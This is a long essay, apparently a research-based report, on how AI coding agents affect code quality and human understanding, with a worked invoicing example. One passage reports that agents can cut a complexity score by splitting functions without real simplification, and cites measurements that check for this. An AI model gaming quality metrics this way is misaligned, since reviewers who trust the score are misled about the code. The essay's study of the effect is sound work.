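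Feedback during the work has a much larger effect than a prompt at the start. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had a program measure every function an agent had just changed and report those with a complexity above 6, so that the agent could simplify them before continuing. They tested four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Average erosion never rose above 0.022. When the same models got reminders without measurements, they finished with erosion between 0.05 and 0.70. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminders alone accounted for most of the reduction in erosion.

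So erosion doesn't have to rise when agents extend their own code. But agents can lower the score without making a program much simpler. In the invented search program, an agent could split the 19 decisions in `search` among three functions with complexities of 8, 7 and 7. Erosion would drop from 0.80 to zero, although the program would still contain every decision. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The same models wrote 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so some of the simplification was real. A reader may find short functions easier to follow or get lost among them. Orlanski and colleagues' list of habits to avoid includes "a ton of helper methods".

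The simpler code wasn't measurably more correct either, and one analysis by Chapados and colleagues suggests a small loss in correctness on these problems when agents also got reports on their test coverage.

Erosion and verbosity are only proxies for how hard code is to understand, because neither study asked people to explain the programs or change them. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02), while program length had a stronger one (−0.21). The measures can also miss the fault in version A. `order.get("currency", "USD")` adds no branch and takes one short line, so a program full of such defaults could score well.

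### Whether it matters to the next agent

If agents will do all the maintenance, a team might not care that people find the code confusing. The team would then need to know whether agents do worse when they build on each other's code. Two studies reached different conclusions about this.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from existing projects and had agents write them again. After confirming that the human and agent versions both passed the project's existing tests, they gave an agent the same follow-up task on each. The agents usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13 percentage points.

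The usual complexity scores for the agent's version didn't explain the difference. Differences in input checking or error handling were a better clue, such as when the agent's code returned an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. Patel and colleagues found that, when only one of the two versions led to success, such a difference raised the odds that it was the human version by 83%.

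This is the closest anyone has come to testing Ronacher's complaint, and it partly supports him. But a language model did the labelling, and it could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to the changed behaviour. The models studied were also fairly old, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 sequences of three real changes from Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes both to the developers' code and to their own earlier work. Their completion rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own work, and 14 points lower if the earlier tests also had to pass. The drop was concentrated in code that already failed some of those earlier tests, which the agents had never seen. They almost never fixed these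 faults later. When their earlier work passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well on it as on the developers' code.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the problems agents pass on to each other come mainly from broken behaviour, and little from how the code is written. This doesn't quite fit with Patel and colleagues' result, since the agents' code in that study had passed its tests too. The size of the projects and tasks may be part of the reason. Half of Pan and colleagues' projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a typical change took 17 lines, whereas Patel and colleagues found their largest loss in tasks that involved several files of a professional project. The newer models may also write better code.

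Neither result makes version A safe. An agent could extend it without difficulty, pass every earlier test, and go on recording euros as dollars.

People also benefit from clear code as long as they review changes. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a programmer who reviews changes to a 15-year-old project with over a million lines, points out that people have to read and touch less code for each change when a project is maintainable. To review a change to version A's default, a person has to look at receipts, refunds and the sales report, whereas version B has the rule in one line.

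### When a fallback is right

The best-known argument for tolerant software comes from the early internet. In the 1980 specification of TCP, a protocol for exchanging data reliably between computers, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". This became known as the robustness principle. Many organisations were writing their own networking programs from specifications that were sometimes unclear. A program that rejected every irregular message would have lost contact with machines whose software its programmers could not fix.

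The shop is in a similar position if it also takes orders from an online marketplace. When the marketplace sends "eur" in lower case, the shop can safely store "EUR", because "eur" can't mean anything else. When the marketplace sends no currency, the shop can set the order aside for an employee to check, which avoids guessing the currency or losing the sale. Since this happens before the order reaches the database, the rest of the program can still rely on every stored order having a currency.

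A fallback is also right when stopping would do more harm than continuing with reduced function. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up within a minute of launch because its guidance system tried to store a number too large for the space reserved for it. The system treated this as a fatal error and shut down, as its backup had just done. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data.

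Most of the shop's cases are easier. If the service that suggests other products fails, the page should leave out the suggestions and let the customer buy the coat. The shop stores no invented value and can record each failure so that someone repairs the service.

Martin Thomson and David Schinazi criticised the robustness principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023). They accept that tolerance is convenient while a system is new, but argue that it does damage over time. If every receiver quietly accepts a sender's mistake, the sender's programmers never hear about it. Other programs come to depend on the mistake, and eventually anyone writing a new program has to copy it. They would rather people kept maintaining a protocol and made programs fail on unexpected messages where possible, so that somebody fixes the cause.

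Version A's default could become permanent in the same way. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* cites Hyrum's Law, which holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not it is documented. If the shop used that default for the marketplace's orders too, the marketplace's programmers might notice that the shop treats orders without a currency as dollar orders, and stop sending the currency for those. Removing the default would then break those orders.

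Postel's advice made most sense when nobody could correct the other side. The shop wrote both the new checkout page and the database, so it can correct the page's mistakes and has little reason to tolerate them.

But the same essay argues that existing code is worth more than a new replacement because it has survived real use. An old fallback or check that looks pointless may have been added because something went wrong two years ago, so a reviewer should look into its history before having an agent delete it.

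### Signs a reviewer can check

A reviewer can look for three of these signs in the code itself. The fourth shows up only in use.

- **Swallowed errors.** The code catches an error and continues without telling anyone. A common form returns an empty list when the database can't be reached, so that "no orders today" and "the database is down" look the same. The reviewer should ask who would find out.
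- **Defaults for impossible cases.** The reviewer can ask for an example of how the value could be missing. If nobody can produce one, the default should probably go, and the code should fail if the case ever occurs. If the case is real, the team should fix it where the data enter. Defaults for money, identity or permissions need the closest look, because a plausible wrong value can do more harm there than a crash.
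- **Duplicated checks.** When several parts of a program check for the same problem, often nothing prevents it at the source. A search for `"USD"` would find all three of version A's fallbacks in seconds.
- **Fewer crashes alongside more data corrections.** Suppose the shop's crashes fall from 40 a month to 5, while the number of orders that staff correct by hand rises from 3 to 30. The faults may have moved from the error log into the accounts. Growth in sales could also explain the corrections, so the shop should compare them per thousand orders. It should include corrections that customers and the accountant ask for, because a wrong amount produces no error message, and the Post Office mistook Horizon's wrong amounts for theft.

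## Whether people must write code to understand it

A reviewer can recognise a default for an impossible case only if they know the code well enough to tell which cases are possible. A programmer who had written the shop's refund rules by hand would probably know. But an agent could write those rules in minutes, so the shop needs to know how much more people learn from writing code than from reviewing it, asking questions about it or having a machine explain it. The experiments on this question are small, and many participants were students.

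### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. In a crossover design, each participant wrote the code for one small Java task themselves, used a chatbot for another, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Which task was done under which condition varied from person to person.

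Oertel and colleagues did not tell the participants that their understanding would be tested. Once each participant's two programs had passed a set of hidden tests, the researchers planted four errors in each program, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. They also planted five errors in a finished program for the third task, which the participant had never seen. The participants then had to find the errors by reading the code.

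| | Self-written | Written with the chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, adjusted for task, order and experience | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Correct code wrongly marked as an error, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People spent 20% less time searching for errors in their own code than in code they had produced with the chatbot, and they found 11% more errors in their own code. Oertel and colleagues tested these two differences only in combination, as the time per error found, which was 22% lower for self-written code. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to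 38%.

Participants spent 52% less time per error on the chatbot code than on the unseen code (p < 0.001). This was about five-sixths of the reduction they achieved with code they had written themselves. However, they had not read the unseen code before they started searching it, so the experiment can't show how writing code compares with spending a quarter of an hour carefully reviewing another person's program.

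The experiment may also have measured memory more than understanding. Someone who knows a poem by heart will notice a changed word without understanding the poem. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that people who rated their understanding of their code one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time per error. Memory of exact wording fades, and nobody repeated the test months later. If the shop changes its refund rules in two years, the person who wrote the code for them may have lost much of this advantage.

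Participants found errors more slowly when more of their final code came from the chatbot, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. They were slower still when both were true. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, and weaker programmers may simply have relied on the chatbot more. In interviews, ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped once the tests passed, and said, "That's a problem for my future self."

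Participants took 14 and a half minutes on average to produce a program with the chatbot, and almost 25 minutes without it. However, when they used it, they spent half a minute longer searching for errors and missed about one more error in every three programs.

These figures come from single methods, which are blocks of code that do one job. The chatbot was a fairly small model that the researchers ran themselves, and nobody used a coding agent. When an agent writes 4,000 lines while the programmer does something else, the programmer does much less of the prompting, judging and correcting that probably taught these participants something. The gap could therefore be larger with agents. It could also be smaller, since Oertel and colleagues mention that a better model may write code closer to what the programmer expects.

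### What other experiments measured

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

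Both groups then had to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning, this time with only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues explain that these students had better code to start from but knew it less well. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot throughout did better.

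People who used the agent did worse when asked which elements their code contained, which of two equivalent snippets was theirs, and what a snippet was for. They did not do clearly worse on the fourth type of question, which asked how the website would behave if a snippet changed. Someone who has to change a program safely needs to predict the effects of a change more than they need to recognise their own snippet, so the overall score may exaggerate the practical harm.

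In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how well 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once that none of them had used. The programmers completed two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant able to write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower, a gap the paper gives as 17%. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was on debugging questions, perhaps because the typical participant without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, whose products the result does not favor.

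In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two similar features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines. They worked first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and spent half as long on the first part of the work. On questions about the application, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.59).

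Oertel and colleagues report that a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference in understanding between working with AI and without it. But some developers let the AI direct their work. They did well while they had it, but struggled to answer questions about the code or apply what they had learned to a new task.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments that found no difference were the smallest. With 15 participants, Qiao and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding. Their participants always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which may also have hidden a loss.

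The participants also had to understand different code. Balepur and colleagues asked students about programs they had built from a few starter files. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about code that was already in the application, which the students hadn't written under either condition. Each new feature took about 80 lines, or 2% of the application, so writing it by hand could teach them only a little about the rest.

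Professional programmers mostly work on existing systems, so this matters when choosing what to write by hand. If the shop's programmer writes the refund rules, they will probably know those rules better. But the experiments give little reason to expect them to know the order and money modules better too, except for the parts they have to read while writing the rules.

### Typing is not what teaches

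People who used the same tool often learned very different amounts. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
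| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the participants without AI averaged 67%. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result scored higher, but with only two people, both could easily have been good programmers anyway.

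Shen and Tamkin also compared nine participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand with nine who pasted it, and found that their quiz scores were much the same. If writing code teaches people something, it is probably because they have to choose what to write and find out why it doesn't work. Similarly, five participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment thought they knew where to look for the planted mistakes because of those they had made while programming.

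Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the eight students who understood the application best with the other seven. While using Copilot, the top eight went from writing code back to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The other seven spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, three times as much as the top eight. One student pasted in Copilot's first solution and passed all 13 tests, but scored 5 out of 15 on understanding.

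The students who used the agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also differed in how they prompted it. Nine turned requirements into technical instructions, such as which part of the page should show a message, and averaged 74% on the questions about their code. The 25 who copied requirements into their prompts averaged 65%, although the two groups had known about the same amount beforehand. Some students did both, so the groups overlapped.

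The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged only 64%, whereas people who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment tended to score high. Perhaps some of the six asked because they were already confused.

All these comparisons have the same weakness, which is that the researchers assigned the tool but let the participants choose how to use it. Programmers who reread their code may understand it better because they reread it, or they may be better programmers who would have understood it anyway. The way people use AI may well matter more than whether they use it. To show that, researchers would have to give every participant the same agent and require a random half to question it about its code.

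### Learning to read code

Even if people can understand a program without writing it, they may first need experience writing other programs. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood their games better, whichever tool they used. But in the first task, beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' code. An employer who judged the students by their finished games couldn't have told which of them could review an agent's work.

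Shen and Tamkin's result matters most because beginners who let an assistant fix every error get less practice at debugging, a skill they will need if their job later consists of checking what agents write. Most of the people interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error.

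People can practice on code that customers don't use. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated code that contained deliberate bugs, and many reported that this gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs. About 64% agreed that they understood code better when they had written it themselves, and fewer than 6% disagreed. The students were judging their own learning, so these results don't show how much the exercise taught them.

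A company could therefore have its junior programmers write code by hand as training, even where an agent would do it better. This decision is separate from deciding which parts of the product need a human author. For example, the shop's report page, whose code can safely go unread, would be a good exercise because a beginner's mistakes there would do little harm.

### How much a person can review

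*The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (threedots.tech) describes a feature that seemed simple and wasn't critical, but came to 50,000 lines of agent-written code. If a person can read 300 lines an hour with full attention, reading the feature once would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and few people can keep up that attention for eight hours a day.

The essay argues that this reading is also harder than reading one's own code. People who write code already know the context and come across unusual cases as they go, whereas a reviewer has to reconstruct the context and may never think of those cases. Its author doesn't recommend going back to writing by hand, because he thinks that would be slower, even counting the hours spent correcting the agent. He wants agents to write more readable code. He often doesn't read the code that controls a page's appearance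 if the page looks good and works.

An article on cognitive debt from O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, gives an illustrative estimate that human review adds 15 to 30 minutes to each change. At that rate, reviewing ten changes a day takes two and a half to five hours. If agents double the number of changes, the same reviewer needs five to ten hours, and at the upper end has to skim, leave changes waiting or let some through unreviewed. The article also cites a figure from Faros AI, a 31.3% rise in merges that no person or agent had reviewed.

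Osmani writes that senior engineers used to be able to review code faster than junior engineers could write it, but a junior engineer with an agent can now produce code faster than a senior engineer can check it.

### Why approval is weak evidence of understanding

The record of an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code, so a security audit proves little about whether anyone understands the code. One example on threedots.tech is a merged change called "stuff" that added almost 1.3 million lines. It had no description, and the only comment was "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

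In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, more careful approval was associated with better understanding. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits separately for each file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who accepted edits without reviewing them averaged 62%. The more careful students also knew more at the start, but they still averaged less than the students who had to write or adapt their code with the chatbot.

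This is some evidence that review teaches less than writing, but the students had no particular reason to study the edits. A professional who will have to repair the program may read it differently. A team can check whether its reviewers understand the code by asking them to predict what it will do in a case that the tests don't cover.

### The use of friction

Review and authorship mostly concern what one programmer knows about one part of a system. In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, Ronacher (2026) focuses more on what a team understands in common. He argues that friction used to maintain this understanding. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask the colleague questions, and might also have to talk to another team whose service depended on it. Ronacher recalls conversations in which he and a colleague, before they could change their system,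 had to work out again why it behaved as it did.

With agents, one programmer can add a new way to log in, another can add a cache and a third can rebuild the database. Each change may be reasonable, but the programmers don't have to talk to each other or read the code they are changing. Ronacher compares the result to the Tower of Babel, where work stopped when the builders could no longer understand each other, but he says that work on software continues.

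Developers' own accounts partly support him. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey comparing programming with and without AI, they reported that when they used AI, they talked through problems with colleagues less, reviewed fewer changes, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are impressions, and some of the lost conversations may have been about trivial things.

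*Verification-Conditioned Use* suggests that many of them were. In 12 of its 13 reports, questions about syntax, library choice and implementation had disappeared because AI answered them. Senior colleagues were still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Those questions probably do more to keep a team's understanding aligned than questions about syntax, so the loss may be smaller than Ronacher fears. But a junior programmer has to realise that there is a business rule to ask about, and has no reason to ask if an agent has picked one without saying so.

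Friction also wasted a lot of time, for instance when a programmer waited two days for a colleague to explain something the documentation should have covered. A team could deliberately keep the useful friction. The shop might require two people to talk before anyone changes `money` or `orders`, the modules that most of its other code depends on, and let agents answer questions about the rest of the code.

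### Understanding code without writing it

A programmer can write the design first and leave the code to an agent. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, the students who gave the agent technical instructions scored higher, and the people who wrote prompts in their own words searched faster. Both groups had to think about the structure before they saw any code. However, a design rarely settles every detail, and Osmani points out that some requirements become clear only during the work. The designer will understand the rules and structure they chose but will still have to find out what the agent added.

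A short quiz before merging is one way to check for that. O'Reilly repeats one engineer's rule of thumb, which is not to submit agent-written code to the team before passing a five-question quiz on what it does. For the shop's refund code, the questions might be:

1. A customer paid €100 and has already got €80 back. What happens if they ask for another €30?
2. Why does the code refuse that request instead of paying the remaining €20?
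3. Two requests for €60 arrive at the same moment. Can both succeed?
4. The bank doesn't reply. Does the shop's record show a refund?
5. The shop wants to keep a 5% fee on returned goods. What would have to change?

The second question has a good answer only if someone chose the rule and recorded the reason. To answer the others, a person must make predictions or plan a change, which tests understanding better than listing the file's functions.

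O'Reilly cites no trial of such quizzes, but psychology experiments suggest they could help. Oertel and colleagues describe work by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who handed part of a mental task to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When people had to use the aid but knew about the test beforehand, the loss almost disappeared. A programmer who expects a quiz may therefore read the code more carefully from the start.

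A language model can write the questions, as one did for many of those Balepur and colleagues asked students about their own code. Two students who answered a dozen of the questions without seeing the code got 38% right, when guessing would have given 50%, so the wording didn't give the answers away. But a model that missed the case of two simultaneous requests when writing the refund code may also leave it out of the quiz, so a colleague should add a question or two.

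O'Reilly also suggests having the agent build a small, disposable visual tool, such as one that steps through a complicated parser or lets someone click through a change to a database. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Chou and colleagues in which 16 people used an interface that drew an agent-written project as a graph. The interface shifted their understanding towards the relationships between components, but this doesn't show that they understood more overall. For the refund code, such a tool should run the real code on whatever amounts the programmer enters. If the agent only draws a diagram of its interpretation of the code, the diagram can be wrong in the same way as a written explanation.

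Rebuilding part of a program by hand comes closest to having written it. Working only from the rules, the shop's programmer could write their own version of the forty lines that decide on refunds, then run it and the agent's version on the same requests. Any difference would point to a mistake or to an unstated decision by the programmer or the agent. The results on typing suggest that copying out the agent's lines would teach much less. In a quicker exercise, a colleague plants a few errors in the agent's code and the programmer looks for them, as Oertel's participants did. Neither exercise seems to have been properly tested as a way of understanding agent-written code.

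Explanations with a quiz, visual tools and discussion in a shared space together add about an hour to a critical change, by O'Reilly's rough estimate. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, writing a short method by hand took only ten minutes longer than producing it with a chatbot, so writing forty lines of refund rules by hand may be the quickest way to understand them. Writing a 50,000-line feature by hand isn't realistic, so the team has to decide which few hundred lines are worth the extra hour.

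## A worked example, and how to keep the decision up to date

Suppose four engineers run an invoicing service for 300 small businesses. The company is invented. Its ledger records who owes what, its access control decides who may see those records, and other code works out the tax and lays out the invoices. Staff also have an internal dashboard of sales figures. The company is about to move its records to a new database with a script that will run once. Agents write most of the code. Judging each part by the criteria for choosing code gives this result:

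| Part | Lifetime | Dependants | Worst harm | Who can ask for an explanation | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger and its stored format | As long as the company | Layout, dashboard, customers' exports | Wrong balances, with no correct record left | Customers, their accountants, the tax office | Debits equal credits; nightly comparison with the bank | Human-written: the format and the payment rules, about 250 lines. The rest is human-designed and reviewed |
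| Access control | As long as the company | Every page and export | One business reads another's accounts | Customers, the privacy regulator | A proven login library; tests with users who should be refused | Human-designed and reviewed |
| Tax rules | Years, with yearly changes | Ledger, layout | Hundreds of wrong tax returns | Customers, the tax office | An accountant's worked examples; last year's invoices | Human-designed and reviewed |
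| Invoice layout | A year or two | None | Invoices go out without a detail that the law requires | Customers | A check that every required detail appears and every amount matches the ledger | Unread with this evidence |
| Internal dashboard | Unknown | None | Staff misjudge the month's sales | Staff | It can't change any data; its totals match the ledger | Unread with this evidence |
| Migration script | One weekend | None, but the ledger keeps its output | Damage to every customer's records | Customers | A trial on a copy; a comparison of every old and new record | Unread with this evidence, but a person designs the conversion and reads the comparison program |

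### The two hardest parts

There is a good case for letting an agent write the whole ledger, since bookkeeping is centuries old, agents have seen plenty of it, and the checks are strong. But nobody at the company has chosen a rule for dividing a payment among overdue invoices. Suppose a client owes three overdue invoices of €100, €200 and €300, and pays €250 without saying what it is for. The service adds a €10 late fee to every overdue invoice that still has a balance. If the money goes to the oldest invoice first, two invoices stay open and the client owes €20 in fees. If the service spreads it across all three, the client owes €30. The checks can't show which rule is right, because debits equal credits either way and the bank's records show only that €250 arrived.

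The engineers came across this question only when one of them tried to write the code, so she writes the payment rules herself, and a format that records which invoice each payment went to. If the format stored only the remaining balances, nobody could later undo a wrong split. Once the company has settled the rules and recorded its reasons, an agent could write the next version following a person's design.

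Like Atlassian's clean-up job, the migration script runs only briefly but could do great harm, because it touches all two million ledger entries. The company limits the harm by running the script on a copy and leaving the old database unchanged. A separate program compares every old entry with its new version, which gives stronger evidence than is available for most unread code. The team doesn't need the 3/n rule, because it can check every entry the script will ever handle.

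The comparison can still miss errors if it defines "the same" wrongly. The old database stores local time and the new one stores universal time, so an invoice that a Berlin customer issued at 00:30 on 1 January is now dated 23:30 on 31 December. All the amounts still match, but a report that uses the stored date without converting it would put the invoice in the previous tax year. So an engineer writes a one-page list of what each old field becomes, and reads the comparison program to check that it follows the list. The comparison also has to finish before customers start using the new database, because after a week of new invoices, going back to the old one would mean entering that week's work again.

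### The reading budget

The agents add 10,000 lines a week, which is a plausible figure. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them.

Each of the four engineers can spare three hours a week for careful reading. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, that gives:

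```
reading capacity:    12 hours × 300 lines    =  3,600 lines a week
share of new code:   3,600 / 10,000          =  36%
```

If the agents doubled their output, or the code were hard enough to halve the reading speed, the share would fall to 18%. Each reader of a change uses up budget, so 500 lines that two people read count as 1,000.

The reserved parts come first, because spreading the 36% evenly would leave almost two-thirds of the changes to access control unread while someone spent time on changes to the dashboard. In a quiet week, the reserved parts might account for 2,000 lines, which leaves some time for spot checks elsewhere. A busy week might bring 700 lines for the ledger, 900 for access control, 800 for tax and 1,800 for the tests and comparison programs. That makes 4,200 lines, 600 more than people can read.

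The engineers could make the numbers fit by reading 350 lines an hour, but they would then be skimming the code that they had decided to read carefully. They have better options:

- **Wait.** Changes to reserved parts stay out of the product until someone has read them. Meanwhile the agents can work on the layout and the dashboard.
- **Shrink the reserved part.** If 700 of the 900 lines for access control only draw a settings page, the engineers can move the 200 that decide who may see what into their own module. The total drops to 3,500, which fits.
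- **Remove code before reading it.** One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees found the same 1,000 lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. An agent can delete most of this if somebody asks.
- **Replace reading with better evidence.** A machine-checked proof that no payment changes the wrong client's balance would take some of the ledger out of the budget, though someone would have to read its specification.
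- **Add time.** Two more hours would cover this week's excess.

If the reserved parts exceed the budget every week, the backlog will keep growing. An excess of 600 lines a week adds up to about 31,000 lines in a year. The company then has to slow its agents down, hire another reader or drop some features. It could also decide to leave more code unread, but it should do that by changing the table and accepting the risk, rather than by letting tired reviewers approve whatever is left at the end of the week.

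### Code that changes status

The table describes the service on the day the engineers drew it up. Suppose that an agent then spends an afternoon building a page that shows a business's clients what they owe, for use in a sales demonstration. The link to each invoice ends in the invoice's number, and anyone who changes the number can see somebody else's invoice. This is harmless as long as the invoices are made up. One customer asks to keep the page, and by the next spring 40 businesses are paying for it. The code hasn't changed since the demonstration, but the invoices are now real, and anyone can still see them by changing the number in the link.

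Phoenix thinks teams miss this kind of change because no event marks the point when a module stops being disposable. He admits he has been careless about this himself. He generated client and internal tools quickly, correctly threw many of them away, and never checked whether other code had come to depend on any of the rest.

But there often is an event, which happens somewhere other than in the code. The first payment for the new page appears in the sales records, and the database's log shows when a new program starts reading the ledger. The company could re-check a part whenever one of these things happens:

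- someone first pays for it or puts real customers' data into it;
- another program starts using its output;
- it gains permission to change data, spend money or send messages;
- staff start using it to make decisions about people;
- the last person who could explain it leaves.

A fixed date every three months would catch changes that nobody noticed.

Phoenix expects teams that leave too much code unread to slow down gradually, without a dramatic failure. He would watch whether work increasingly overruns its estimates across several teams when no single explanation accounts for it. Two-day jobs that start taking four days are worth investigating. But he gives no data, and estimates also go wrong because customers ask for harder things or managers want optimistic dates.

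### Testing the person who can explain it

The re-check for the invoicing service might go like this:

1. **List what is in use.** The engineers start from the running servers, scheduled jobs and monthly bills, because a forgotten script won't be on the architecture diagram.
2. **Look at the table again.** They ask whether each part's lifetime, dependants or possible harm has changed.
3. **Name someone who can explain each part.** Reserved parts should have two people, in case one leaves. For unread parts, the person has to know what the evidence is and whether the checks still run.
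4. **Test that person on a change or a fault.** For the ledger, a colleague might ask what would have to change if clients could pay an invoice in three instalments. The engineer predicts which records and rules the change would affect. An agent then makes the change in a copy, and the two of them look for anything the prediction missed.
5. **Close the gap or change the status.** If nobody can explain a reserved part, someone gets time to study it. Until then, the agents don't change it.

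Storey recommends something similar to the third step. According to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), she would put up an architecture diagram and ask who can explain each component. She thinks such questions reveal more about a team's understanding than any deployment metric.

Asking is a good start, but people can be wrong about what they know. On one of Storey's student teams, the member who supervised the AI seemed to know all the code, but admitted being unable to make a requested change. If the team had recorded only a name, the code would have looked well understood. The fourth step would have exposed the problem earlier.

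### Warning signs from practitioners

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources from February 2025 to September 2026, and collects the signs that programmers say they watch for. Some appear in records that many teams already keep: repairs take longer after a failure, a growing share of changes cause failures, and the team has to reverse more changes because nobody understood an unusual case. Others are habits, such as reviewing less deeply, avoiding parts of the system, or pasting an error message into a chat without first guessing at the cause. Another sign is that developers can build new features easily but struggle to fix a function from six months ago.

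One source suggests a quarterly audit in which a team picks the files that change most often, notes which ones AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each file. Another suggests measuring the percentage of rules whose reasons nobody knows. If the invoicing service has 40 tax rules and nobody can explain why ten of them exist, that percentage is 25%.

To prevent the loss of understanding, the sources give mostly familiar advice, such as keeping changes small, recording reasons, and requiring an explanation before merging. To recover lost understanding, they suggest walkthroughs, rotating code ownership, and having two developers retype and discuss a complicated algorithm that AI wrote. The discussion probably helps more than the retyping, since programmers who typed out an assistant's code in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned no more than those who pasted it.

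This is weak evidence. Of the 76 sources, 58 are articles by practitioners and 11 come from companies or vendors. People who write about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually sceptical. Tavantzis and colleagues don't report how many sources support each idea, because they wanted to describe programmers' accounts, not estimate how common they are. Many of the accounts also respond to a single post by Storey, a co-author of the review, so they aren't independent. The review leaves future research to test whether the signs track understanding and whether the practices restore it.

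The signs are also ambiguous. Repairs may take longer because the easy faults no longer happen, and a module that everyone is afraid to touch will look healthy because it has no failed changes. It is therefore worth running the test on any part that shows a bad sign, without skipping other parts just because their signs are good.

Tavantzis and colleagues advise teams not to judge individuals by comprehension scores, because people would then hide what they don't know. The invoicing company could record "ledger: one of two could predict the change" and leave out the names.

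### When the model goes away

A team that can explain its reserved code with an agent's help may be unable to explain it without one. Ronacher remembers when programmers had to pay for compilers, but they paid for a compiler once and must keep paying for an agent. He also sees mental dependence in people who can no longer write a bug report or discuss a problem in a chat without a model to supply the context. He worries that people now write some software on the assumption that a machine will help maintain it.

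The invoicing company could lose access to its model because of law, a business dispute, a safety problem or price. Three cases from 2026 give some idea of how this happens and how long the loss lasts.

**The suspension of Claude Fable 5.** Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error,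 and new ones ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8.

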